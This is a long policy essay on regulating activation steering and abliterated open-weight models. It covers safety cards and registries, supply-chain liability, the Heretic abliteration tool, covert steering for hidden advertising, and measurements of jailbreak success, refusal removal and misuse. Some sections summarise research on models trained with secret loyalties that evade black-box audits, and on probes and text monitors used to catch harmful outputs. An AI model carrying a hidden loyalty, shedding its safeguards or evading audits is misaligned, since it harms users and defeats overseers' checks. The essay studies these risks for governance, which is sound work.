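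Chae and colleagues offer a template for a "safety card" that covers the base model and any other models that influenced the new one, its safety training, its responses to realistic attempts at misuse, known failures, and what nobody has tested. Anyone who modifies the model has to update or replace the card, because safety properties do not automatically carry over. The template covers merging two models and includes a warning that parameter editing can remove safeguards, which would apply to abliteration. It has no field for a steering vector. Chae and colleagues intend the template as a voluntary standard, so a legal duty to complete it would go further than they do.

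A card for a vector would need some fields of its own. It should name the exact version of the base model, which matters more than usual because a vector that works on one version may not work reliably on another. It should state how many examples went into making the vector and how many went into testing it. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), for instance, used 16 prompts to make each vector and tested most of the vectors on 100 separate questions. Along with the average effect, the card should give the share of answers that the vector pushes the wrong way, which can be a large minority even when steering works on average. It should also list the other vectors that the maker has tried alongside this one, because Bartoszcze and colleagues warn that one intervention may strengthen or cancel another's effects.

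Some steering researchers already practice this kind of disclosure. *SteerCheck* (2026), an audit of how reliable steering is, reports both the checks that the method passed and those it failed, and does not present steering as a safety guarantee. Its accompanying scripts recompute several of the main results from the saved data in under a minute, without the model or special hardware. Registry operators could reasonably expect something similar from makers whose vectors reach many people.

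Companies that use steered models would also need to keep their own records. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that every AI model in a business should have an AI bill of materials, an inventory modelled on the parts lists that software companies keep. It would cover the model's architecture, data sources, fine-tuning history, components and modifications. A company could list a permanent steering edit to the weights as a modification and a steering vector loaded at run time as a component. The maker could also sign each file cryptographically so that recipients could confirm who issued it and that nobody has changed it since. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) supports such records and signatures, but acknowledges that they depend on wide adoption and that subtle problems in a model's behaviour may still need separate tests.

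One objection is that people ignore disclosures, and nutrition labels and privacy notices have a poor record. Chae and colleagues reply that those are for ordinary consumers, whereas model cards are for technically capable readers. This is convincing for a company choosing a vector for its chatbot, but much less so for the chatbot's customers, who will never see the card and have to rely on someone else having read it. Chae and colleagues also accept that developers have reasons to describe their own models too favorably, and suggest outside audits and checks by hosts, though it is unclear whether anyone can check millions of files.

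### An example: a vector for customer service

Suppose a small software company sells a support chatbot built on an open-weight model. The model is too cautious. It refuses to explain how to get back into a locked account, apparently because the question resembles one about hacking. The company makes a vector that pushes the model towards compliance, meaning readiness to do what the user asks, and publishes it for other businesses. Its registry entry might look like this, with invented figures:

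| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Maker | Company name, address and a named contact |
| Base model | Name and exact version |
| Form | Vector file that works while the model runs; no change to the weights |
| Intended change | More willing to carry out customers' requests |
| Source material | 300 pairs of customer-service messages |
| Ordinary requests | Model refused 12% without the vector, 3% with it |
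| Harmful requests | Model refused 92% without the vector, 70% with it |
| Other side effects | Agrees more often with customers who are wrong |
| Not tested | Arithmetic; languages other than English |
| Test conditions | The company's own prompt; no other vectors |
| Recommended use | Customer support, with a separate filter for harmful requests |

A reviewer, who might work for the host, a regulator or a business considering the vector, can see that it works as its maker intended, because the chatbot now wrongly refuses 30 out of 1,000 ordinary requests, down from 120. But the next row is worrying, because the chatbot also goes along with 300 out of 1,000 harmful requests, up from 80.

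That pattern is realistic, even though the numbers are made up. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), researchers steered several models towards compliance, and all of them then refused fewer harmful requests. The direction weakened refusal in general because it did not separate innocent requests from malicious ones. Steering the models to answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data, also lowered refusals, though by less. A maker with no interest in safeguards could easily skip this test, so the registry should require it for every vector, including those that only change the format of an answer.

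The reviewer can also see what has not been tested. Nobody has tested the vector in Spanish, so a business with Spanish-speaking customers would have to do that itself. The maker used one prompt throughout. People can combine steering with prompting, as Braun notes, so another company's prompt might produce different results. The results apply only to the listed version of the base model, and the maker should repeat the tests if that version changes. Both the vector and the model are available to download, so a doubtful reviewer can rerun the tests.

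The entry would also help after something went wrong. If one company's chatbot started helping customers commit fraud, an investigator could see that it used this vector, contact the vector's maker and warn other businesses known to use it. Without an entry, each business might have to discover the fault separately.

### Companies that steer the models they serve

The registry and documentation described so far cover people who give steering tools to others. But a company can also steer a model itself and offer the public only the result. Technical barriers don't prevent this, because they keep outsiders away from a model's internals, and the company that runs the model already has access.

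Such a company could make a model more favourable to one political party, steer it away from a subject that a government dislikes, or make it flatter people so that they keep talking. A user would see only ordinary text. Steering at run time leaves the weights unchanged, so a company using an open-weight model might be running exactly the weights that outside researchers had tested and found unbiased. For this reason, *The Invisible Editorial Layer* proposes that regulators look at the whole pipeline that turns a user's question into an answer, not just the weights.

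The paper emphasizes hidden advertising, which it calls "probability placement". Suppose a model normally names a certain brand in 30% of its answers when people ask it to recommend running shoes. The brand pays the provider to steer the model until it names the brand in 60%. No answer contains an advertisement, and each one on its own could be honest advice. The known unreliability of steering offers little protection, because the sponsor only needs to raise the average.

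An outsider who asked the question several hundred times might notice the change if somebody had recorded the earlier answers, but would still not know the cause. New training data, a hidden instruction in the prompt and a steering vector could all produce the same shift, and an auditor who sees only text cannot reliably tell them apart. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* separates detecting a bias from attributing it for this reason. Its argument is conceptual and mathematical, so it does not establish how often providers do such things, but it does explain why the public would have trouble finding out. I think this is the strongest part of the case for disclosure, because hardly anyone except the provider can know what the provider has done.

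Providers would have to make this disclosure to two audiences. Users should get a short, plain notice when steering affects political subjects, promotes somebody's products, keeps the model off a topic or weakens its safeguards. If they got a notice for every adjustment of tone, they would learn to ignore them. Regulators or approved auditors should have access to a fuller log of which vectors the provider used, when, at what strength, for what purpose and at whose request. The provider has to update this log as it makes each change. It would also make sense to cover hidden prompts that have the same effect, because otherwise a provider could avoid the duty by changing methods.

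Existing templates mostly do not cover undisclosed steering. Chae and colleagues exclude closed, hosted models from theirs because the provider keeps full control and can enforce its own rules on users, but that control also lets the provider steer a model without disclosing it. The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would include closed models, so a government could extend it by adding a question about what steering is in use.

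### Duties along the supply chain

Records are of limited use unless someone is accountable for what they contain. Open-weight models often pass through many hands, sometimes in several countries, and Casper and colleagues note that this makes it harder to decide who is accountable for harm. They want people to be able to establish what a given model is and how it has changed since its release, but they found no mention of methods for tracing a model's origins in the technical reports for ten widely downloaded models from 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research on inferring whether one model descends from another, which might help when records are missing.

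Adam Hadley wants developers to test whether their guardrails can be removed. He also argues that duties should extend along the supply chain to the hosts and inference providers that stand between a published model and its users. He thinks inference providers are especially well placed to check on customers who run models without guardrails at scale. His proposal concerns abliterated models, so it covers one form of steering directly but applies to vectors that change other traits only by analogy.

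A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable precautions, and liability determines who pays when harm follows. Both should depend on what each party knows and controls. A maker would owe downloaders and foreseeable users an honest description, sensible tests and a correction if a fault were discovered, and would keep the documentation and test results as its record. A host would owe its users clear labels on modified models and a response to credible complaints, and would record both. Chae and colleagues suggest that hosts could also remove or restrict models that people repeatedly misuse. An inference provider would owe its customers an accurate account of the model it runs, and would owe the public reasonable checks on high-risk customers. It would record the model version, any steering and any serious incidents.

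Licences could pass some of these duties from one party to the next. Chae and colleagues propose a revision of Apache 2.0, the most common licence in their sample, that replaces the copyright notice with a model card and adds an acceptable use policy. But the Centre for Future Generations cites reports that Meta's open-weight models were used for military purposes their licence prohibited, and concludes that legal terms offer little practical security once the weights are public. Standard open-source licences also disclaim most liability, so a duty that protects outsiders would have to come from legislation or the courts. The Centre also suggests that better tracing could eventually make it safer to release more capable open models.

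The customer-service vector shows how records would help assign responsibility. Suppose another business downloads it, ignores the recommendation to add a filter, and its chatbot helps someone commit fraud. If the maker had published that the vector reduced refusals from 92% to 70%, most of the responsibility should lie with the business that ignored this result. If the maker had known about the reduction but left it out, the business would have a good claim against the maker. If the maker had never run the test, its responsibility would depend on whether a careful maker would have done so, which is easier to decide once a registry requires the test.

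## The case for leaving steering tools open

Under the third policy, anyone could make, publish and use a steering tool without barriers or registration, and the law would deal with any harm they did with it. Someone who used a steered model to defraud pensioners would face the same charges as someone who wrote the fraudulent messages by hand.

GitHub, a large site for sharing program code, already works on roughly this principle. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported on Heretic, a free program on the site that automates abliteration. According to the version in The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), GitHub bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because it considers such code educational and a net benefit to security work. Publishing a way to break into a program often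 helps security, partly because the program's maker can then fix the flaw and send out an update. This reasoning applies only in part to steering tools, because nobody can send an update to every downloaded copy of a model.

Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, argued publicly for unrestricted models until his death in November 2026. He made much of his case in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from that May. He accepted that criminals use such models but did not think this justified keeping them from everyone else.

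### Models as information tools

Weidmann compared an AI model to a search engine. Both process and retrieve information and have many uses, and he saw criminal use as a consequence of their being tools. A search engine will find pages about poisons for a novelist, a toxicologist or a murderer, and society mostly relies on the police to deal with the murderer.

The comparison with search engines leaves out much of what models do, such as writing working code, fitting answers to the user's circumstances and responding to follow-up questions. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, an American consortium for research on counterterrorism, told NPR that he worried most about encouragement. Some abliterated models respond cheerfully to a plan for a bombing, and a person with no other company might take that as support, which a search engine would not offer. Search companies also remove some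 results, so even if models were just like search engines, it would not follow that they need no limits.

The word "tool" fits a steering vector better than it fits a model. A vector's only use is to change a particular trait. The technique that weakens refusal can also reduce a model's flattery of its users, which is the opposite of what Hunter fears. This is a decent argument against banning the technique as a whole, but a weaker one against banning a program like Heretic, which is built to remove refusals.

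### Who sets the limits

Weidmann also objected that a "very small set of entities", meaning the large companies that make closed models, decides what is acceptable. He said this created a stifling intellectual climate in which he did not want to work. Newsbomb's *«Η μάχη για την ελευθερία της σκέψης»* ("The battle for freedom of thought") reports that in his last post about Heretic, he warned that control over AI models could come to threaten freedom of thought as well as freedom of expression.

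People with no connection to Heretic share part of this worry. On the Munich Center for Machine Learning's *Digdeep Podcast* (2026), Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann discuss how mechanisms meant to protect people from misinformation and harmful content could also be used for censorship. As more people get their information through AI, whoever decides what models may tell them gains influence over public debate.

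Some evidence suggests that developers shape political answers. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* tested 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia with questions about a broad range of political figures. It distinguishes "hard censorship", such as a refusal or an error message, from "soft censorship", in which the answer omits or plays down something important. Soft censorship is harder for users to notice because the answer looks complete. Times Higher Education describes a cruder case, in which xAI's chatbot Grok had instructions to ignore all sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI quickly removed the instruction after it became public, and a co-founder blamed a single employee.

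Open steering tools let people change an open-weight model whose restrictions seem wrong, whether those restrictions concern politics or innocent questions that sound dangerous. The tools would not have helped Grok's users, who reached the model through xAI's interface and could not access its activations. People can also switch to a different developer's model, and the UK AI Security Institute counts lower market concentration among the benefits of open weights. Switching is easier than steering for most people, but it doesn't help if all the developers impose the same restriction.

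The argument from autonomy is strongest when people steer a model for their own use. It is much weaker when a company steers a model that other people rely on, since those people have not chosen the change. A registration policy that exempted private use would therefore give people most of what autonomy requires. The remaining dispute is about publishing tools. People who want to steer a model but lack the skill rely on others being free to share their tools, and a duty to register might discourage some of them from sharing.

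### Defenders who need models that imitate attackers

A bank training its staff to recognise scam calls needs convincing examples, which a model may refuse to write. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails can help catch criminals and support cybersecurity research. Hunter added that police might use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Both men mentioned these uses while warning about the same models, so their testimony is more persuasive than a promoter's would be.

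Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, made a related point in The Irish Times. A model trained without dangerous material might be too "naive" to recognise that someone was using it maliciously. If so, leaving that material out could weaken the model's defences as well as its usefulness to defenders.

None of this shows that everyone needs an unrestricted model. A police force or an established security company can prove who it is, so a developer could give it a version that refuses less. But much of the world's software depends on volunteers, and a volunteer who wants to test a program against realistic attacks may have no employer to vouch for the request. If attackers can get an unrestricted model elsewhere, they don't need anyone's approval, so restrictions could hinder defenders more than attackers. How much more depends on how good the alternatives are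 and how easy they are to find.

### Unrestricted models for the powerful

Weidmann's broadest argument, which he made to NPR, was that if the powerful have unrestricted models and nobody else does, this will "lock in power structure forever". Part of his premise is true, since the developer of a closed model can still steer it.

One version of this danger is a secret loyalty, which makes a model advance the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites an argument by Davidson and colleagues that secret loyalties to the leaders of institutions are a key risk factor for AI-assisted coups. If the public could not inspect models, it would have little chance of discovering such a loyalty.

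Free steering tools would only partly correct the imbalance, because they work on open-weight models and the most capable models are closed. NPR, citing the International AI Safety Report, reports that open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year. Even with access to the same models, a company with a data centre can run thousands of copies while a private person runs one, probably of a smaller model. Openness also helps people who want to hide something in a model. Lamerton and Roger built secret loyalties into open-weight models, and anyone who distributes modified models could try the same. Letting outsiders inspect influential models, including closed ones, would protect the public, but permission to publish steering tools does not give them that access.

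### What questioning a model can miss

Researchers want access to a model's internals partly because its behaviour may not reveal what it has learned. Barez and colleagues point out that developers choose how a model learns but not what it learns. If a model has learned to deceive, safety measures based only on its behaviour may fail, and further questioning may only produce more of the same answers.

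Steering lets researchers test whether an activation pattern causes a behavior, which they cannot do from the model's text alone. A pattern that appears whenever a model flatters someone might cause the flattery, or it might only represent the user's desire for approval. Asking more questions will not show which is true, but removing the pattern and asking the same questions again may.

White-box access also lets auditors measure how a model behaves after someone has changed it, which is why the UK AI Security Institute supports full-access audits of open-weight models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe a different problem with closed models in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. An evaluator who can test only the commercial product sees the model through its filters, which may hide what the model can do. Developers can solve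 part of this problem more simply by switching off the filters, without exposing any activations.

Tendencies that appear only in special circumstances are the hardest to find by questioning a model. Lamerton and Roger trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage violence or sabotage in favour of a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. Otherwise, the models were to behave as ordinary assistants. The training worked about equally well at all three sizes. The loyalty appeared in roughly 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it, in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views, and in at most 1% when a different politician stood to gain.

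Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of getting the models to reveal the loyalty through text, such as asking directly or writing the start of the answer for the model to continue. They also varied how much the auditor knew. Some auditors knew only that models can have hidden aims, some knew to look for a secret loyalty, and some knew what kind of user would trigger it. None of them detected the loyalty in a total of 3,150 answers across seven trained versions. When the auditor knew which politician to ask about, the highest detection rate for any method on any model was 17%, and most combinations of method and model still detected nothing.

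The experiment shows how badly questioning can fail, but it did not test whether examining the models' internals would have worked better. For that, Lamerton and Roger cite a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, in which some teams trained models to have hidden objectives and other teams, given different amounts of access, tried to uncover them. Methods that separate a model's activations into individual features could recover a hidden objective, whereas asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. It remains unclear how well these feature-based methods would work against a model trained to defeat them.

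Auditors can also examine a model's training data, rather than questioning the model or studying its internals. When Lamerton and Roger had another AI model read samples of the training data, it picked out examples that had taught the loyalty, although it became less precise as they mixed in more harmless data. An auditor of a closed model might therefore gain as much from access to the training data as from access to the activations. For an open-weight model, the activations are usually more practical to study, because anyone with the weights can examine them, while the developer may never have published the data.

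### When access to internals improves safety

Finding a hidden objective in an experiment is different from making models safer in everyday use. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared methods that use internals with ordinary ones under matched conditions. The part of the study on control measured how well each method stopped a model from complying with harmful requests. It compared three kinds of steering, all intended to make the model safer, with DPO, a common form of training in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

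Training clearly outperformed steering. Averaged over three open-weight models, one well-known jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals) succeeded 41% of the time, both with no added protection and with contrastive activation addition, the standard steering method. A newer steering method lowered the rate to 31%, while training with direct preference optimization (DPO) lowered it to 3%. Steering came closer to DPO, and sometimes beat it, when only a small set of carefully chosen examples was available.

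Further training on harmless material weakened DPO's protection, and the same jailbreak then succeeded against the DPO models 44% of the time. Steering did not solve this problem. The steered models also became more vulnerable, and the jailbreak's success rate reached 60% against those using the newer method.

Internals were more useful for monitoring. Guan and colleagues compared text monitors, which are separate models that read a conversation, with probes, which are small classifiers that read the activations of the model producing the answer. Given one harmful and one harmless response, the best text monitor would score the harmful one higher 99.6% of the time, and the best probe 98.2%. Another probe reached 97.1% with far less computation. The text monitor needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation as this probe, because it had to run a second model while the probe reused activations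 that had already been computed. When monitoring responses as they were generated, this probe raised false alarms on 1.7% of the safe ones, compared with 5.8% for the text monitor, but caught slightly fewer of the harmful ones.

In a last experiment, Guan and colleagues used a probe to block suspicious answers from a model that had lost much of its DPO protection. The average success rate of two jailbreaks fell from 50% to about 4%, while wrongful refusals rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. This gives limited support for access to internals, because the probe read the activations of a second, larger model that had been fed the protected model's answers, not those of the protected model itself. Running the second model also removed the compute savings of probing the first one directly. Text monitors could trigger the same kind of blocking. The attacks also weren't designed to fool the monitor,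 so a determined attacker might do better.

On this evidence, reading activations improves routine safety work more than changing them does. A rule that covered only tools for changing activations would not restrict probes, although the same software often does both. It would hinder tests of cause and effect, and attempts to find out how a modified model behaves. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods for studying internals can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss, and they list false confidence and malicious exploitation among the field's risks.

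### Whether managed access would be enough for researchers

Supporters of barriers can reply that researchers need only permission, not open tools. Charnock and colleagues lend this some technical support by pointing out that a developer can combine an interface that keeps the weights private with accounts that expire automatically and log what each person does. They think leaks are possible but unlikely, and that practices from other industries could probably manage the security risks. Some of the more advanced privacy tools are still awkward to use. For example, secure enclaves, which allow work on protected data, require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

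Companies currently offer much less. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators often get only text access, limited information that they frequently can't verify, and days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some more recent evaluations have lasted longer and included access to the model's written reasoning.

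The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, and match the lowest, text access with minimal information, to what the code calls "best practice". An evaluator at that level could not apply a steering vector. They match white-box access to the code's category for "more innovative" processes.

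These arrangements are for testing models shortly before release, when every extra day may delay a product. A scheme for academic research could run for months without delaying a release, so the short deadlines are not strong evidence about how such a scheme would work. The evidence about who gets access is weaker still. Charnock and colleagues relied largely on reports published by companies and evaluators, which describe the people who received access but not those who asked for it without success or never asked.

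Independent researchers still have reason to worry about being denied access. The institutional confirmation that Wybitul proposes, for instance, would shut out a person working alone. Requiring approval would also slow studies that cover many models. If all the models that Da Silva and colleagues tested had been under managed access, the team would have needed permission from every developer, and a single refusal would have left the comparison incomplete.

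A more serious difficulty is that developers may choose their own critics. Many outside assessments are voluntary, so a company that dislikes an evaluator's findings may be free not to invite that evaluator back. Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage among the risks to a company when evaluators publicize a model's faults, and non-disclosure agreements among the safeguards it can use. An agreement written to protect trade secrets could easily protect the company's reputation too. Charnock and colleagues also point out that wider access makes it harder for a developer to report only its best results, provided evaluators can keep returning to the same version of a model. Letting a public body decide who gets access, and guaranteeing researchers the right to publish after a short security review, would answer much of this objection, but getting access would still take longer than downloading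 a file.

Researchers do not need permission to use today's open-weight models, and new restrictions would not take away the copies they already have. But restrictions would hurt research on later models, because researchers without access would have trouble finding out whether results from today's fairly small models still hold for the later ones.

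## How much danger steering tools add

When a steered model helps somebody commit fraud, the steering tool accounts for only part of the harm. The same person might have got similar help from the original model, from a cleverly worded prompt, from a model that someone had trained further, or from an ordinary web search. The danger that a steering tool adds is whatever remains after subtracting the best of those alternatives:

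added danger = harm with the tool − harm with the best alternative still available

Nobody has directly measured how much danger steering tools add. Researchers have measured parts of it, such as how many modified models are in circulation, how often they agree to harmful requests, and whether their answers go beyond what a search engine finds. Rules written specifically for steering tools would be justified if the tools add a lot of danger, but would mostly inconvenience people who steer models for harmless reasons if they add little. A steering tool also adds less danger when used by a skilled programmer, who has several other ways to make a model comply, than when used by a beginner.

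### How far modified models have spread

Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 in May 2026, according to an NPR report on WXXI News. By then, the site had more abliterated models than models with guardrails removed in other ways. Noam Schwartz of Alice told NPR that removing guardrails used to take a senior specialist at a leading lab, but now anyone with a cheap laptop can do it.

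Heretic, the free program that automates abliteration, probably explains much of the growth. The Financial Times published its investigation of the program on 25 May 2026, according to Dr. Web's *Sicher?*, a German article. Futurism repeats the newspaper's main figures, which came from Heretic's creator, Weidmann. Since late 2025, people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, and others had downloaded those models 13 million times. A later figure, also from Weidmann, is more than 100 million downloads on Hugging Face alone, according to HeadTopics' *Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot*, a summary of a report by the German technology site heise. The two totals may not cover the same files, so they don't reliably show how fast use is growing.

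Weidmann worked on Heretic until his death in November 2026. The program is open source, so other people can continue developing it, and the models it has already produced still work.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) gives an older but more careful count, based on a search of Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". As of 9 September 2025, the search found 8,608 repositories, most of which hold a single model. They had about 43.1 million downloads in total, excluding 837 repositories with no figures. One ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million at the time. The search covered every method of modification, and its keywords included "roleplay", so it will have caught models that nobody had steered and perhaps some with intact safeguards.

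A model's download count can differ widely from the number of people who use it. Someone who runs a model on a freshly rented machine every day may download it every day, while a thousand people who use one copy through a website add only one download. Such shared use of uncensored models was rare in October 2025, when *Uncensored AI in the Wild* counted one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. It may be becoming more common. In September 2026, heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* reported on a start-up that makes money from models without refusals. According to heise, these models help security teams but also create new risks of misuse.

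In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face by tracing which models and training data each one came from. One of them, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had more than 19 million downloads. It is an original release from the French company Mistral and never had safeguards to remove. Someone who wants a model that does not refuse can therefore sometimes get one without modifying it.

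### What is known about misuse

Modified models mostly run on people's own machines, where the original developer cannot see what the models do. Evidence of misuse is therefore patchy and comes from products, forum posts and court cases.

Lin and colleagues have the most systematic evidence. They examined 188 AI applications listed in online directories and found that 52 ran on uncensored models. They also found 229 such programs on GitHub, and 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums. The listings mostly concerned erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced forum members also taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for the chatbots that criminals sell. Some of the role-play involved sexual content about children. One service, Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. These findings show that there is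 a market for uncensored models, including for illegal material. However, the figures include models made by fine-tuning and merging as well as by abliteration, and the forum listings are evidence that people wanted to commit crimes but don't establish that anyone succeeded.

NPR's examples have the same weakness, since neither includes a victim. In one, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing. In the other, a user on a cybercrime forum wanted a model's help with scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic.

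Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) mentions a tracker with more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical assistance in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The total does not separate modified models from ordinary chatbots, so it is little evidence of how much danger steering adds. A link to a death also does not mean that the attack would have failed without AI. Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation, points out that prosecutions come months or years after the conduct they describe. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that misuse is rare.

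### How much more willing a modified model is

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports a test of 20 modified and five unmodified models on 50 unsafe requests. The modified models complied 80.0% of the time and the unmodified ones 19.2%. Small models were sometimes as compliant as much larger ones. The requests ranged from instructions for committing crimes to breaches of European or Chinese rules on AI, and partial answers counted as compliance. The gap in seriously dangerous help could therefore be larger or smaller.

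Ordinary chatbots also help with things they should refuse. In a test that Gizmodo covered, researchers asked mainstream chatbots for help with planning violence. Even Claude, which performed best, refused practical help in only 49 of 72 cases.

Tech Against Terrorism ran a broader pilot on terrorism and published the results on 1 July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed. Two of the open-weight models were abliterated versions that others had already published. Each test was a single question in English, with no follow-up or jailbreak. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they began with a refusal but then supplied the content anyway. The two abliterated models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

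Abliteration adds less danger where the original model would have answered anyway, and the unmodified models differed a lot in safety. Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. Two unmodified Mistral models ranked at the bottom, alongside the abliterated ones. Refusal rates also varied by subject, from about 80% for requests about explosives to only about a third for those about edged weapons, firearms or improvised chemical weapons.

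The pilot also shows how much a user can gain by lying about their purpose. The testers worded each request with a harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, or as research. Although the technical content was identical, compliance was 17% when the user admitted a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher, which takes no skill. If these averages include the two abliterated models, the figures for the other 25 are probably a few points lower. Either way, a false claim of research closed only part of the gap.

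More elaborate prompting closes much more of it. *Steering Externalities* allows a direct comparison, because the same three open-weight models faced 400 harmful requests with and without steering, and with and without an automated jailbreak that kept rewriting the request. The steering was meant only to make the models more helpful with ordinary questions. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded:

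| Model | Neither | Steering only | Jailbreak only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 16.0% | 77.0% | 94.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.0% | 38.5% | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 3.2% | 25.5% | 71.0% | 93.5% |

Steering added between 16 and 37 points for someone who never uses a jailbreak, and between 10 and 23 for someone who already had this jailbreak. Deliberately removing refusals would presumably add more than steering for helpfulness did. These are also small models from 2023 and 2024. If newer models resist jailbreaks better, prompting would work less well on them and steering would add more.

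A modified model also has practical advantages over a jailbreak. A jailbreak takes some expertise to write, and a provider that notices it can block it. An abliterated model on a private machine takes no such expertise to use, and no provider can block it.

### Whether the answers beat a web search

A model that answers harmful requests adds little danger if its answers are wrong or easy to find elsewhere, so Tech Against Terrorism compared the models' answers with web search results. As Hadley describes the method, an AI agent ran searches equivalent to the prompt and collected what a competent person could find in a similar amount of time. Graders then judged how far the model's answer went beyond those results. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, they also had to consider whether the answer was accurate.

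By this standard, around a third of all responses gave usable uplift. Much of that uplift must have come from unmodified models. Two of the 27 models were abliterated, and they would have produced about 7% of the responses if every model answered the same number of questions. Even if all of their responses gave uplift, the unmodified models would account for the remaining 26 or so percentage points. Hadley also reports that 15 of the 27 models went beyond public information at least once on weapons of mass destruction or explosives, and at least 13 of those must have been unmodified.

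The comparison depends on how good the searching agent was, because a poor search makes any model look more dangerous. A web search also leaves out libraries, private forums and experienced accomplices. The published summary includes compliance rates for the two abliterated models but no information on how useful their answers were. Measuring what abliteration adds would require comparing the uplift from each abliterated model with the uplift from the original model.

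The pilot probably understates the risk for other reasons too. It covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse that the organisation has listed, and it left out the follow-up questions that real users ask. Hadley argues that with people who radicalise themselves online, the main danger is that a model can correct their mistakes and encourage them over many conversations, which a search for one decisive piece of information would miss. This is plausible, but the pilot cannot support it because it asked only one question per conversation.

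Hadley also has a stake in such testing. Tech Against Terrorism designed, paid for and graded the benchmark. It wants developers to test for terrorist misuse before every release, and offers to help build its list of misuses into their tests. This stake doesn't justify dismissing the findings, which fit the other evidence on compliance, but another group should repeat the comparison with web searches before governments rely on it.

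The original model's knowledge also limits what steering can add. If Bas and Novak are right that steering cannot supply missing facts, an abliterated model will contain roughly the same information as the original. The most common size among the models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* was about 8 billion weights, which is small enough for a home computer but leaves much less room for specialist knowledge than the largest models have. The same steering tool will therefore become more dangerous as stronger open-weight models appear. Hadley notes that researchers have already removed refusals from a model with a trillion weights. Few people could run that model at home, but a company in a permissive country could offer it to anyone with an account.

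### Safeguards lost by accident

People can weaken a model's refusals by accident as well as on purpose. Steering for a harmless trait can do this when the direction for that trait overlaps with the direction for refusal.

Suppose a model had only two activations and the first measured refusal, so an activation of (3, 1) would score 3 for refusal. The steering vector for some harmless trait might be (−0.6, 0.8). Adding 2 × this vector gives:

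(3, 1) + 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.6)

The trait is stronger, as intended, but refusal has fallen from 3 to 1.8, so the model may answer requests it would have refused before. With the vector (0.6, 0.8), refusal would have risen to 4.2, and the model might have started refusing harmless questions.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in six open-weight models from three families, with between 3 and 32 billion weights. They made vectors for traits such as self-awareness, openness and flattery, then sent the steered models harmful requests from a standard benchmark, either plain or with one of two simple jailbreaks. An AI judge decided whether each response was unsafe.

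Depending on the model and the trait, steering raised the share of successful harmful requests by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Li and colleagues report these changes with percent signs, but they calculated each one by subtracting the unsteered rate from the steered rate. A rise of 57 points could therefore take a success rate from 10% to 67%, not to 15.7%. The largest changes occurred with jailbreaks. On plain requests, the change was usually less than 15 points.

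A trait's name did not reliably predict how steering towards it would affect misuse. Steering towards flattery or openness generally made models easier to misuse, as one might guess. Steering towards coordination with other AI systems or towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made them harder to misuse, though the latter also made them refuse many more innocent requests. The overlap with refusal predicted the effect much better. Under one of the jailbreaks, it accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in each of the five larger models, but it had no predictive value in the smallest.

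Li and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that larger models are more susceptible. Under the same jailbreak, the average change was about 21 points in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights but about 13 points in the 32-billion version.

If refusal lies along a single direction, removing a vector's overlap with that direction before applying the vector should solve the problem. Doing so helped, but typically reduced the changes by only 15% to 25%. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, so the vector can still affect the others, or that later layers may recreate the removed part.

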